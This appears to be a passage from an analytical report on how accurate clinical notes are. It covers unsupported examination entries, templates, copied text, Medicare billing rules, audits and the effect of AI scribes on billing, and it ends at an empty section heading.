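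A doctor could reasonably defend the phrase as shorthand. The doctor may have asked "Anything else bothering you?" and the patient said no. The researchers' checklist recorded specific symptoms, so it presumably gave no credit for such a general question. An insurer or a court might still read the phrase as a claim about 14 systems. The defence also doesn't apply to the systems that doctors named individually, and the recordings failed to support 46 percent of those.

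The phrase also seems to have changed what doctors recorded more than what they discussed. They discussed a median of five systems in visits where they used it and four in visits where they didn't, so having a quick way to finish the note did not lead them to ask less.

### How far to trust the count

The counting rules favoured the doctors. Some symptoms could belong to more than one system. Dizziness, for example, could be neurological or cardiovascular. The researchers assigned these symptoms so that the doctor was credited with as many systems as possible on the recordings and claimed as few as possible in the notes. One examination step could also count for several systems, so a doctor who felt the bones of a patient's neck was counted as having examined both the neck and the musculoskeletal system.

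The entry for a body system counted as supported if the doctor had done any one step of that examination. For example, if a note described heart sounds, pulses and swollen ankles, but the doctor had only listened to the heart, the cardiovascular entry would still count. The share of individual statements that were true may therefore have been lower than 53 percent.

Other parts of the study's design could also make the notes look less accurate than they were. An undergraduate observer may have missed something a physician would notice, or been elsewhere when the doctor went back to the patient. An attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, also signed the final notes and could edit them. If the attending had examined the patient separately, an accurate addition would have looked unsupported, because the observers followed only the resident. These gaps probably explain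 some of the 669 unsupported examination entries. Careless observation probably explains few of them, since pairs of observers who independently watched the same 53 patients agreed 96.8 percent of the time.

All nine doctors came from one training programme. The study lost 60 visits when three doctors withdrew after learning its real purpose. If they had reason to be embarrassed about their notes, the remaining sample looks better than it should. *Electronic Health Records* (2019), a commentary published alongside the study, lists the use of residents among the study's most significant limitations, since trainees may not know the compliance rules. But some evidence suggests that senior doctors do worse. In *Comparison of accuracy of physical examination findings in initial progress notes*, Yadav, Kazanji and colleagues (2017) reported inaccurate findings at a rate of 5.3 percent for residents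 and 17.3 percent for attending physicians.

Human scribes, who write the note while the doctor sees the patient, made little difference to how much of the note was confirmed by observation. Observation confirmed 36.7 percent of the review of systems and 53.6 percent of the examination with a scribe, compared with 40.1 and 52.8 percent without one. This may be because the doctors could edit the scribe's text, or because the scribes started from the same ready-made text. All the visits with scribes took place at one hospital, so this is also a comparison between hospitals, and Berdahl and colleagues warn that the study was too small to detect such differences.

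### False entries cluster where they matter least

Unsupported entries were much more common in parts of the examination that had little to do with the reason for the visit. Berdahl and colleagues counted how many of the documented examinations of three body regions lacked support in three groups of patients.

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen, urinary tract and genitals |
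|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
| Abdominal, urinary or genital symptoms | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

Of the documented examinations, 7 of 101 (7%) were unsupported when the region matched the complaint, compared with 75 of 155 (48%) when it didn't. Some numbers are very small, especially in the top row, and nobody has validated this way of analysing notes. Relevance also isn't the only influence, since doctors seem to have listened to most patients' chests whatever the complaint. But the difference is too large to be explained by a few unnoticed glances.

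The pattern suggests that the doctors examined the parts of the body relevant to the complaint but documented a fuller examination, which US payment rules at the time rewarded. Most of the entries are therefore unlikely to be deliberate attempts to deceive readers about the patient's illness. A colleague reading such a note about a patient's stomach pain can mostly rely on its description of the abdomen.

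The same colleague should not rely on what the note says about the ears. An examination that seems irrelevant on the first day may matter later, for instance if the patient returns with a fever and somebody wants to know whether the throat was already red. The doctor can also misjudge what is relevant, and is then likely to skip an examination that would have exposed the mistake.

Some false entries concern the patient's main problem, too. PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a 38-year-old man in hospital after a motorcycle crash. From the fifth to the tenth day, the trauma team's notes contained identical examinations, including the words "moves all extremities", which the software had carried over from an earlier note. On the ninth day, a nurse recorded that he could not move his legs. A second scan on the thirteenth day showed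 a large collection of blood pressing on the spinal cord, and six months later he was still almost completely paralysed below the neck injury. The notes don't show whether the doctors skipped the examination or performed it and left the old text in place. A correct entry might not have brought the scan forward, but leg movement was a highly relevant finding in this patient.

### Actors and hidden recorders

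Doctors may be more thorough when they know someone is watching, and researchers can avoid this problem by using actors who pose as patients. In *How accurate is the medical record?*, S. J. Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) had eight trained actors, each playing one of four cases, visit 36 physicians unannounced and secretly record the conversations. According to the summary in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, the notes from 105 visits contained 181 false findings and omitted 455 that they should have included, or about 1.7 false findings and 4.3 omissions per visit.

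An auditor who looked only for false entries would have missed more than two thirds of these errors. The counts don't show what share of all entries was false, because that depends on how much the doctors wrote. Two false entries are a larger share of a ten-line note than of a five-page one.

Dresselhaus and colleagues had already used actors in 1996 and 1997, and published the results as *The ethical problem of false positives* (2002). They randomly chose 20 residents and attending physicians at two US veterans' medical centres and sent each eight actors, for 160 visits. The actors reported what the doctor had done, and the researchers scored both these reports and the medical records against criteria for good care of four common conditions.

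For 6.4 percent of the items, doctors recorded doing something the actor had not reported. The false positive rates were higher, at 33.0 percent for physical examination, 30.4 percent for diagnosis, 16.6 percent for history and 8.2 percent for treatment. This is probably because they have a different denominator. A false positive rate normally means the share of skipped steps that were recorded as done. Suppose a doctor should do 100 things, does 80 of them, and records those 80 plus five of the 20 that were skipped. The five false entries are 5 percent of the items, 25 percent of the skipped steps, and about 6 percent of what is in the record. Berdahl and colleagues report shares of what is in the record, so their 53 percent is not directly comparable to the 33 percent.

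The two studies fit together fairly well once their different denominators are taken into account. The items that Dresselhaus and colleagues scored were all relevant to the patient's condition, and doctors perform most relevant steps. If doctors performed and recorded 80 percent of these steps, and also recorded a third of the ones they skipped, about 8 percent of the entries would be false. That is close to the 7 percent of relevant examinations that lacked support in the emergency departments. The 80 percent is an assumption, but the calculation shows how a doctor's notes can be mostly right about the relevant region even if the doctor often records skipped steps as done.

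Dresselhaus and colleagues doubted that most of the physicians they studied regularly falsified records on purpose, but they could not rule out fraud in some cases. An actor playing a patient may also forget, or fail to notice, part of an examination.

The most recent of these studies, *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), used real patients. Eleven clinicians at five US veterans' clinics let the researchers film 49 visits, and pairs of reviewers compared each note with a transcript. Nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that the reviewers could not find in the transcript. Only 15 of the 49 notes fully reflected the medical problems that patients had raised. Forty-five notes included psychological or social problems that the clinician had raised, but only 22 included those that the patient had raised.

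The "nearly half" is the share of notes with at least one unsupported detail, however long the note. Some of those details will have been true, since transcripts leave out silent examinations. In an older study covered by the review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, even video recordings captured a median of only 48 percent of the consultation's content, and as little as 10 percent for some clinical actions. The omissions are stronger evidence than the unsupported entries, because the reviewers could read in the transcripts what the notes had left out.

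Despite these faults, the reviewers gave the notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.5 for succinctness. A set of notes can therefore get a respectable average score even when many of them contain something that nobody can trace to the visit.

### How much of this is the template's fault?

A template could produce a false entry by recording normal findings by default. NORCAL Group, a malpractice insurer, describes a family doctor whose software inserted a paragraph of normal findings for every body system unless the doctor ticked "abnormal". One patient's record showed a normal abdomen at each visit until he was found to have advanced stomach cancer. His family sued, and the doctor could not remember whether the man had ever complained about his stomach. *Orthopedics Case Study*, from another insurer, The Doctors Company, describes a template that supplied a "normal exam" for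 whichever body part the doctor selected. The patient in that case eventually lost a leg below the knee.

Other templates require a click, but the normal answer is still the quickest to enter. *Variability in documentation of neurological and psychiatric examinations among emergency department patients* lists the options in one emergency department's software. A doctor can tick a single box for "coordination intact" or mark five separate signs as positive or negative. Another single box covers all the cranial nerves, which control the eyes, face and tongue, among other things, and take a series of small tests to examine properly.

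Insurers write about cases that went badly, so their accounts don't show how often templated notes describe things that did not happen. The observational studies give frequencies, but none of them compared notes written with and without a template. Berdahl and colleagues list auto-filled text among the influences they could not investigate. The researchers at the veterans' clinics call templates a likely contributor, but templates were optional there, and the researchers don't report whether the notes that used them were worse.

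Some evidence points to the doctors' own habits. In the emergency department study, each physician's accuracy was similar at both hospitals, although only one hospital had scribes. Dresselhaus and colleagues tested physicians on the same eight cases and found false positive rates ranging from 9.8 to 39.7 percent. The visits in that study took place about 15 years before the US government began paying hospitals to adopt electronic records, so doctors were making false entries even before modern templates made it easy.

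*Structured reporting in radiology*, a systematic review, includes a 2012 study by Hawkins and colleagues in which pre-filled reports alone did not change the error rate. However, radiologists can check a normal finding against the image in front of them as they dictate, while an emergency doctor finishing a note at the end of a shift would have to go back to the patient.

The most direct evidence against the template comes from Yadav and colleagues, who compared 500 initial patient notes from before and after a Michigan hospital replaced paper with an electronic record in July 2012. Each patient had a condition that guaranteed a particular finding. A patient with an amputated leg, for example, can't have two normal feet. Fierce Healthcare reports that the other conditions were a permanently irregular heartbeat, a narrowed heart valve, a breathing tube, and a stroke that had weakened one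 side of the body.

| Expected finding | Paper notes | Electronic notes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Inaccurate | 4.4% | 24.4% |
| Missing | 41.2% | 17.6% |

Omissions fell by about 24 percentage points, while inaccurate findings rose by 20 and correct findings by only 4. Most of the net gain in completeness for these patients was therefore wrong information, but a manager who judged the new system by its completion rate would have seen a large improvement.

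Yadav and colleagues attributed the inaccuracies to templates, copied notes and macros, which are shortcuts that insert a block of text. That seems right, but all three arrived at the same time as unfamiliar software, and the comparison covers only the first year. The 24.4 percent figure also covers only patients for whom a normal finding was bound to be wrong. For most other patients, the same auto-filled sentence would have been correct even if no one had examined them, so this method would not have detected the missing exam.

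## How does copied text carry errors from note to note?

A template can insert the same normal finding for every patient, whether or not anyone checked. Copied text is usually more reliable at first, because a clinician typed it to record something they saw or decided. It becomes inaccurate when the patient's condition changes and nobody updates the text.

### From Monday to Thursday

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked notes from an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. One note contained the copied words "ScVO2 improved today and stopping dobutamine". ScVO2 measures the oxygen left in blood returning to the heart, and dobutamine helps a weak heart pump. Since a doctor first wrote those words, the patient's ScVO2 had fallen and staff had restarted the drug. The dates below are invented to show how this can happen.

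| Day | What happens | How the sentence gets into the note | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | ScVO2 rises and the doctor stops dobutamine | The doctor types it | Yes |
| Tuesday | No change | The same doctor copies Monday's note and edits another part | Roughly, but "today" is wrong |
| Wednesday | ScVO2 falls and staff restart dobutamine | A second doctor copies Tuesday's note and adds a line about a fever | No |
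| Thursday | The patient is still on dobutamine | A third doctor copies Wednesday's note | No |

The notes for Wednesday and Thursday contain a false entry, although nobody typed anything false during these four days. Words such as "today" and "new" go out of date especially fast because their meaning depends on the date of the note. Another note from the same unit contained "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past 24 hours to check the position of tubes. Often the author forgets to update the copied text. Clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025) admitted that they sometimes did this, especially in hectic settings.

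Some copied statements were never true. *Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest pain. His record listed a history of "PE". The doctor read this as pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and ordered a scan to look for another. The patient said he had never had a clot. Nearly ten years earlier, somebody had written "PE" to mean "physical examination". A physician had probably then pasted it under past medical history by mistake, and others copied it forward until it also appeared on his problem list.

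Copying also spreads omissions. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes a case from a malpractice insurer in which a clinician copied a medication history that left out amiodarone, a heart drug the patient was already taking. The patient developed amiodarone poisoning.

Repetition makes such errors harder to recognise. Suppose a doctor's own finding is wrong one time in ten. If four doctors examined the patient independently, the chance that all four would be wrong is one in 10,000. If three of them copied the first, the chance is one in ten, but the chart looks the same. An extraction agent that treats the four notes as four sources will trust the finding too much, as a human reader would. In the case of the supposed embolism, the emergency doctor corrected the record, but Hirschtick worried that later doctors might still believe the many older notes over the single correction.

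### How long an error lasts

Suppose clinicians copy each note from the one before, and each new note has a 10 percent chance of correcting an inherited error. An error in the first note has a 90 percent chance of appearing in the second, an 81 percent chance of appearing in the third, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … equals 1/0.1, so the error appears in 10 notes on average, counting the first.

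| Chance that each new note corrects the error | Average number of notes with the error | Chance that more than 20 notes contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 36% |
| 10% | 10 | 12% |
| 30% | 3.3 | Less than 0.1% |

Ten notes cover ten days for a hospital patient with one note a day, but they span four and a half years for someone who visits a clinic every six months.

The chance of correction probably isn't constant. It may fall as the error comes to look established, and then the error would last longer than the table shows. A correction may also fail if the next author copies from an older note. If one correction in five fails this way and the process starts again, the average rises from 10 notes to 12.5. The calculation also assumes a single chain of notes, but a surgeon and a physiotherapist may both copy from the same note, and someone then has to correct the error in two places.

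### How much of the text is copied

The most direct way to measure copying is to have the software record where each character came from. Wang and colleagues did this in 2017 with 23,630 hospital progress notes from the University of California San Francisco. Hospital clinicians usually write a progress note every day to update the patient's condition and treatment. The National Academy of Medicine's *Characterizing the source of text in electronic health record progress notes* summarises the study. The American Medical Association's *Copy, paste, repeat* reports that in a typical note, the people writing the notes had typed only 18 percent of the text, copied 46 percent, and imported 36 percent from sources such as laboratory results. Medical students, residents and senior hospital doctors differed little. According to *How Original*, a conference abstract, earlier methods could not separate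 typed text from text that updates automatically each day, such as the last 24 hours of vital signs.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) had no such tracking but analysed far more notes: all 104 million written about adults in the University of Pennsylvania's health system from 2015 to 2020. A program moved through each note one word at a time and checked whether the next ten words occurred in the same order in an earlier note about that patient, or earlier in the same note. If so, it marked all ten as duplicates. It marked 50.1 percent of about 33 billion words. Of the duplicated text, 45.9 percent matched a note by a different author.

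Ten words in a row rarely match by chance, but they can match because two authors used the same template, so duplicated text isn't always copied text. The method also misses paraphrased text. The duplicated share rose from 33.0 percent for notes written in 2015 to 54.2 percent in 2020, but part of that rise may come from the method, because the collection began in January 2015 and the program had few earlier notes to compare with the first ones.

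*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) most clearly shows the difference between duplicated and copied text. The study covered 2.7 million outpatient notes at Oregon Health & Science University and found that the median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. For about a million of these notes, the researchers also compared the text with the same author's previous note on the same patient and counted the words that recurred in the same order. The median share of repeated words rose from 47.9 to 58.8 percent. Character tracking, available for the last two years, showed that clinicians had copied only 14.7 percent of the text in 2018, while templates had supplied 55.9 percent. Much of the repetition must therefore have come from templates producing the same words at each visit.

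Grattan and colleagues provide the most recent figures, from 60,127 notes written in the same university's intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022. Over those years, the copied share of residents' notes rose from 42 to 56 percent, while the typed share fell from 18 to 9 percent. Attending physicians did not copy significantly more than before.

| Notes | Typed | Copied | Imported or from a template |
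|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, San Francisco | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Outpatient, Portland, 2018 | 29% | 15% | 56% |
| Intensive care residents, Portland, 2017–2022 | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Intensive care attendings, Portland, 2017–2022 | 26% | 17% | 57% |

How often clinicians must write a note seems to strongly affect how much text they copy. Steinkamp and colleagues found the most duplication in notes that clinicians must keep comprehensive and update at least daily, and much less in notes about single events, such as operations and telephone calls. Clinicians who must write a complete account of a patient every morning have an obvious reason to start from yesterday's note when most of it still holds.

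### Copied does not mean false

None of these percentages is an error rate. A patient's list of past operations may be the same in fifty notes and correct in all of them. Few researchers have checked copied text against a reference standard.

Grattan and colleagues examined 173 residents' notes from 2022. A single reviewer compared the copied passages with test results, orders and the record of drugs given, and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86 percent). Of these errors, 320 were omissions, such as a plan that didn't mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 143 contradicted what staff had done, and 58 described a situation that had since changed. More than 58 were probably out of date, because the researchers counted "No new imaging" among the contradictions.

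Three errors per note is a lot, even in notes with a median length of more than 11,000 characters. But the reviewer checked only copied text, so we can't tell whether typed text would have had fewer errors. Notes with a larger copied share had more out-of-date statements, although the correlation was weak (0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Some correlation was likely anyway, since a larger copied share usually means more copied text for the reviewer to check, so I find it surprising that omissions and contradictions showed none. Perhaps many of them would have occurred without copying, because an author who hasn't noticed a new drug would also leave it out of a typed note.

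Copied examinations are more worrying, because readers assume that each one is new. Thielke, Hammond and Helbig (2007), in *Copying and pasting of examinations within the electronic medical record*, used a program to search 167,076 records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs for copied examinations. About 3 percent of examinations were copies, but 25 percent of patients' charts contained at least one. At 3 percent per examination, a chart with nine or ten examinations has about a one in four chance of containing a copy. Thirteen percent of authors had copied an examination at least once, and 3 percent had copied one from somebody else. In the Portland intensive care unit, 10 percent of the reviewed notes had a physical examination copied entirely from another author.

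Thielke and colleagues only speculated that the copies made records worse, since two examinations of an unchanged patient may really have had the same findings. Their examples of high-risk copying were text from another physician and text more than six months old, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. Hammond and colleagues had reported in 2003 that 10 percent of patients' electronic records contained high-risk copying mistakes. Hirschtick defines these as mistakes with a high potential for patient harm, fraud or a lawsuit, so this figure also measures risk rather than actual harm.

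*Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013) is the study most often cited on actual harm from copied text. The researchers searched 212,165 primary care visits at two US health systems for patients who returned unexpectedly or were in hospital within 14 days. Physicians then read a selection of these records, along with some from ordinary visits, and confirmed 190 diagnostic errors. In 14 of these cases (7.4 percent), the clinician had pasted old progress notes into the new one. Copying mistakes contributed to the error in five of those 14 (35.7 percent).

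Copying contributed to five of the 190 errors, or 2.6 percent. Dean (2018), in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, wrongly attributed more than 35 percent of them to copying mistakes. Failure to review earlier notes was more common, with about 29 cases. The reviewers looked for copying only in visits with a diagnostic error, so the study can't show whether errors were more common when clinicians copied.

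Dean cites a systematic review that found only one other study linking copying to patients' outcomes. Turchin and colleagues (2011) studied notes recording diet and exercise advice to patients with diabetes. Patients whose notes contained copied records of advice had poorer blood sugar control than those whose records were newly written. Doctors may have given the advice once, then copied the record into notes for visits where nobody discussed it. It's also possible that doctors who copy more are less thorough in other ways.

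Lawsuits add little evidence that copying harms patients. The Hospitalist reports a 2012 survey in which 53 percent of malpractice insurers had handled a claim involving electronic records, and 71 percent of those claims involved copying. When clinicians copy this much, most charts that reach a court will contain copied text, whatever caused the injury. There is good evidence that copied text contains many errors, but only weak evidence on how often those errors lead to harm.

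### Why clinicians keep copying

Hirschtick reports that about 90 percent of physicians in one survey said they copied and pasted text. Most of them presumably find it useful. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that copying is a rational response to software that requires a separate document for each visit and each author. Some facts stay relevant for years, but other clinicians will probably miss them in an old note. Copying them into the latest note is the main way to keep them visible.

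To measure what happens without this repetition, the researchers counted how many notes a reader needs to open to find 500 words of new text. The number is less than one for hospital admission histories and about twelve for telephone notes, which contain little duplication and about 42 new words each. They therefore warn that a ban on copying would leave the same facts scattered across more documents. American Medical News (2013) describes a proposal by the physician John Halamka that would avoid this trade-off by having clinicians edit one shared progress note, as people edit Wikipedia.

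Copying can also prevent mistakes. A clerk who retypes a list of a dozen drugs could get any name or dose wrong. One administrator told Boonstra and colleagues that she looked up a patient's earlier medication to make sure she had the right drug, then copied it into a request for the physician to prescribe. Otherwise, she would have had to work out the drug herself using Google.

It is less clear that copying saves time. Clinicians told Boonstra and colleagues that it did, but Grattan and colleagues cite outpatient studies in which copying did not help doctors finish their notes sooner and was sometimes associated with delays or more work after hours. Doctors who are already behind may copy more, which would produce the same pattern even if copying did save time. When copying does save the author time, the next reader may lose time finding out what changed.

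PSNet's *Copy and Paste* suggests letting clinicians freely cite past history and other unchanging information, with attribution, but forbidding them to copy recent findings that are likely to change, such as a physical examination. This would have prevented the errors about dobutamine and imaging, but not the one about the embolism, which was listed as past history. Hirschtick recommends that a doctor who copies a history check it with the patient and add a dated statement that it is accurate. The statement needs a date because the next author can copy it too.

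## Did payment rules cause the excess documentation?

For about 25 years, US doctors had a financial reason to produce the kind of text that templates and copying generate easily. Medicare's 1995 and 1997 rules tied the payment for a visit partly to the number of items in the note. The rules applied to "evaluation and management" visits, in which a doctor assesses a patient and decides what to do. Each visit has a billing level, usually from 1 to 5, and a higher level pays more.

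### What a tenth body system was worth

The level depended on the history, the examination and the difficulty of the medical decision. The history had four grades, which the note earned by count:

| Grade of history | Details of the main symptom | Body systems reviewed | Past, family and social history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem focused | 1 to 3 | None | None |
| Expanded | 1 to 3 | 1 | None |
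| Detailed | 4 or more | 2 to 9 | One of the three |
| Comprehensive | 4 or more | 10 or more | All three, for a new patient |

The examination had similar grades. Under the 1997 version, a comprehensive examination needed at least two listed items from each of nine body areas or systems.

Suppose a woman comes to a clinic for the first time with stomach pain. The doctor records four details of the pain, takes her past, family and social history, examines her comprehensively and makes a moderately complex decision. If the note reviews nine body systems, the history is only "detailed" and the visit is level 3. If the doctor adds a tenth system by writing "Skin: no rash", the history becomes "comprehensive" and the visit is level 4. An eleventh system would not raise the level further. In 2020, Medicare paid on average about $109 for a level 3 office visit with a new patient and $167 for level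 4, so adding the tenth system raised the payment by about $58.

The rules also let a doctor who had listed the systems relevant to the complaint cover the rest by stating that all others were negative. Berdahl and colleagues found this phrase in more than half of the emergency notes they studied, mostly without support in the recordings. A top-level emergency visit normally needed ten systems too.

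Extra text could raise the payment for a visit only within limits. For a new patient, the history, examination and medical decision-making all had to meet the requirements for the level billed, so a long note could not justify billing a trivial complaint as a level 4 visit. For a returning patient, only two of the three had to meet them. A long history and examination could therefore support a higher level even when the decision was simple, although Medicare also required the service to be medically necessary.

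### When the counting stopped

On January 1, 2021, Medicare stopped using the history and examination to set the level of office visits. The level now depends on medical decision-making or on the doctor's total time. Medicare extended the change to emergency and hospital visits in 2023. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* describes the aim as reducing "note-bloat" so that doctors include only what they consider medically relevant.

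If the counting rules had kept notes long, notes should have become shorter once the rules were gone. *Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022) presented preliminary results for 303,547 US physicians and other clinicians in 389 organisations, all using Epic software, from September 2020 to April 2021. Average note length and the time clinicians spent in the record did not change. The share of visits billed at level 3 fell by 2.6 percentage points, while level 4 rose by 1.1 points and level 5 by 1.9 points, a relative increase of 24 percent.

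Four months is a short time in which to change how people write. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare*, followed 18,392 physicians for longer, using logs from a competing system, Cerner. They compared the last four months of 2020 with the same months of 2021:

| Specialty | Volume of affected visits | Documentation time per visit, 2020 | Change after a year | Relative change |
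|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family medicine | High | 5.66 minutes | −13.8 seconds | −4.1% |
| Internal medicine | High | 5.99 minutes | −16.2 seconds | −4.5% |
| Cardiology | Moderate | 4.39 minutes | −12.6 seconds | −4.8% |
| Orthopaedics | Low | 2.53 minutes | −6.6 seconds | −4.3% |

All four reductions were smaller than the 19 seconds per visit that Medicare had predicted, and the new rules may not have caused even these reductions. Documentation time was already falling slightly before the change, and neither study had a comparison group of doctors whose rules stayed the same. If the rules were responsible, time should have fallen most in the specialties where they affected the most visits. But in relative terms, it fell about as much in orthopaedics as in family medicine.

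### Why the notes stayed long

Billing changed within months, but note-writing hardly changed. Apathy's explanation is that an organisation can change its billing centrally, whereas thousands of clinicians write their own notes. In a commentary for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, he suggested that doctors may need more time to change styles they developed over years of practice.

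Unchanged templates are the best supported explanation. A template built to produce ten body systems will keep producing them until someone edits it, regardless of Medicare's payment rules. Some clinicians in Apathy's data did shorten their notes, and 55 to 64 percent of the net reduction came from shorter templates and similar tools. Among those who had written long notes, another 27 percent came from less copying. This fits Rule and colleagues' finding that templates supplied more than half of the text in outpatient notes at one university.

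There is much less evidence on quality reporting and fear of lawsuits. Speakers at the meeting where Apathy presented listed both among the reasons for writing notes, along with persuading insurers to approve treatment, but nobody measured how much text each one adds. These reasons are still plausible, since a doctor who worries about being sued has as much reason to record a normal abdomen now as before 2021. If such fears were the main cause, notes would stay long indefinitely, whereas notes that are long out of habit should get shorter over the years.

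Some doctors may also not have known what they could leave out. In a survey of family physicians presented at the same meeting, 45 percent named unclear guidance as a barrier to using the new rules. Of 407 respondents, 39 percent said the rules had reduced their burden, and 68 percent of that group, or about a quarter of all respondents, said they spent less time on documentation. A later survey of primary care physicians was more favourable. Respondents felt that their documentation time had become more "clinically meaningful", according to *E/M changes have led to more clinically meaningful documentation* (Robeznieks, 2025). The American Medical Association, which developed the new rules, funded that survey and published the report on it.

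Neither Apathy nor Maisel and colleagues measured accuracy. Their data came from software logs, which can show that a note still has 14 body systems but not whether the doctor asked about them. An editorial on Apathy's study called for research on the quality of notes, according to Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022). The obvious study would be a repeat of the one by Berdahl and colleagues, who observed emergency doctors in two departments under the old rules. Observers in the same departments today could see whether the share of confirmed entries has risen.

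The old rules probably caused much of the excess. They explain why emergency notes covered so many body systems, including ones unrelated to the complaint. But false entries also occur without them. The physicians in the study by Dresselhaus and colleagues worked on salary for the veterans' health system and still recorded steps they had skipped. The 2021 change also shows that removing a payment rule does not remove the text it encouraged.

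### What the auditors could see

The government noticed the rising bills long before it changed the payment rules. *Coding Trends of Medicare Evaluation and Management Services*, a 2012 report by the US health department's inspector general, found that Medicare's payments for these visits rose by 48 percent between 2001 and 2010, from $22.7 billion to $33.5 billion. Payments for everything else in the same part of Medicare rose nearly as much, by about 41 percent.

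The shift between levels is harder to dismiss. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, analysed about 362 million claims and found that levels 4 and 5 had grown from 25 to about 40 percent of doctor visits over the same period. Patients' average age and reasons for coming had hardly changed, according to *Investigative report suggests suspicious E/M upcoding* (Penn, 2012). The counting rules didn't change in that decade either, so they can't explain the rise on their own. Software that made the necessary text much easier to produce may have contributed, although these figures don't link any doctor's software to that doctor's bills. The Hospitalist reports that the inspector general also identified about 1,700 physicians who consistently billed at high levels, but did not determine whether their claims were improper.

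In a follow-up, the inspector general's reviewers compared claims from 2010 with the medical records. About 42 percent of the claims had the wrong code and 19 percent lacked proper documentation, at a cost of $6.7 billion, or 21 percent of Medicare's payments for such visits, Medical Economics reports. Some of the wrong codes were too low. This kind of review would also miss many false entries, because it checks whether the note supports the bill. If a doctor billed for a comprehensive examination and the template described one, the claim would pass even if the doctor never did the examination.

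HHS OIG's *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014) reports a survey of the 18 contractors that paid Medicare's claims, recovered wrong payments or investigated fraud. Nine said they could identify copied language in electronic records, compared with 11 for paper records. All six fraud investigators said they could identify it in paper records, but only three said they could in electronic ones. A reviewer usually needs several notes to recognise copying, and a single claim often comes with only one note.

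Fifteen of the 18 contractors said they could identify "overdocumentation", which the inspector general defined as inserting false or irrelevant text to support a higher bill. They can presumably recognise irrelevant text from the note, but it's much less clear how they would recognise a false finding that was relevant without evidence from the visit. Only three contractors used audit logs, which record who changed an entry and when. Medicare's managers accepted the inspector general's recommendation to give contractors guidance on fraud, but only partly accepted the recommendation to make them use the logs.

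Hospitals weren't much stricter. Only about a quarter had policies on copying and pasting, according to *OIG recommends fraud safeguards in hospital EHR technology*, the law firm Bricker's summary of another report by the inspector general.

Several large cases since then have concerned diagnoses rather than cloned notes. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. Kaiser Permanente, which insures and treats patients, agreed to pay $556 million over allegations of fraudulent coding, according to Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*. Massachusetts sued another large insurer in May 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which defends hospitals against similar accusations.

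### Do AI scribes raise the bill?

AI scribes make text even easier to produce. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study in which scribes modestly reduced documentation time while notes grew longer, five years after Medicare stopped paying for length in office visits. Doctors still have a reason to write under the new rules, because medical decision-making has its own criteria, including how many problems they addressed and what data they reviewed. Clinicians quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* highlighted scribe features that structure notes around decision-making.

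The most careful estimate of AI scribes' effect on billing is fairly small. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 physicians at the University of California San Francisco who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. They measured relative value units, the points that Medicare converts into payment. Adopters gained 1.81 units a week compared with the others, worth $3,044 a year, and insurers did not deny more of their claims.

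Most of that gain seems to come from seeing more patients. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit, or about $1.30, and had 0.8 more visits a week. Physicians in the sample averaged about seven visits a week, but even at ten, the higher billing per visit would add only 0.4 of the 1.81 units. This estimate is rough because the per-visit and weekly figures come from separate models. Physicians also chose whether to use a scribe, and those who wanted to see more patients may have been more likely to adopt one.

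Reports from vendors and their customers give much larger figures. *Administrative AI* (2026), from the health technology institute PHTI, cites a hospital system where level 5 visits rose by 5 percent and level 4 visits by 7 percent, bringing in $1,004 per provider per month. That figure is about four times the San Francisco estimate and comes from a report on the products of Suki, a scribe vendor. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a rise in recorded diagnoses from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit at Texas Oncology. It also cites Riverside Health in Virginia, where physicians' work units rose by 11 percent and diagnoses that affect Medicare Advantage payments rose by 14 percent.

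Trilliant Health, an analytics company, examined six health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. This is weak evidence about the effect of scribes, because the period includes the 2021 rule change, most scribe adoption came near its end, and there was no comparison group. Trilliant had earlier found that level 4 visits by established patients rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits in physicians' offices generally between 2018 and 2023.

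### Fuller capture or inflation?

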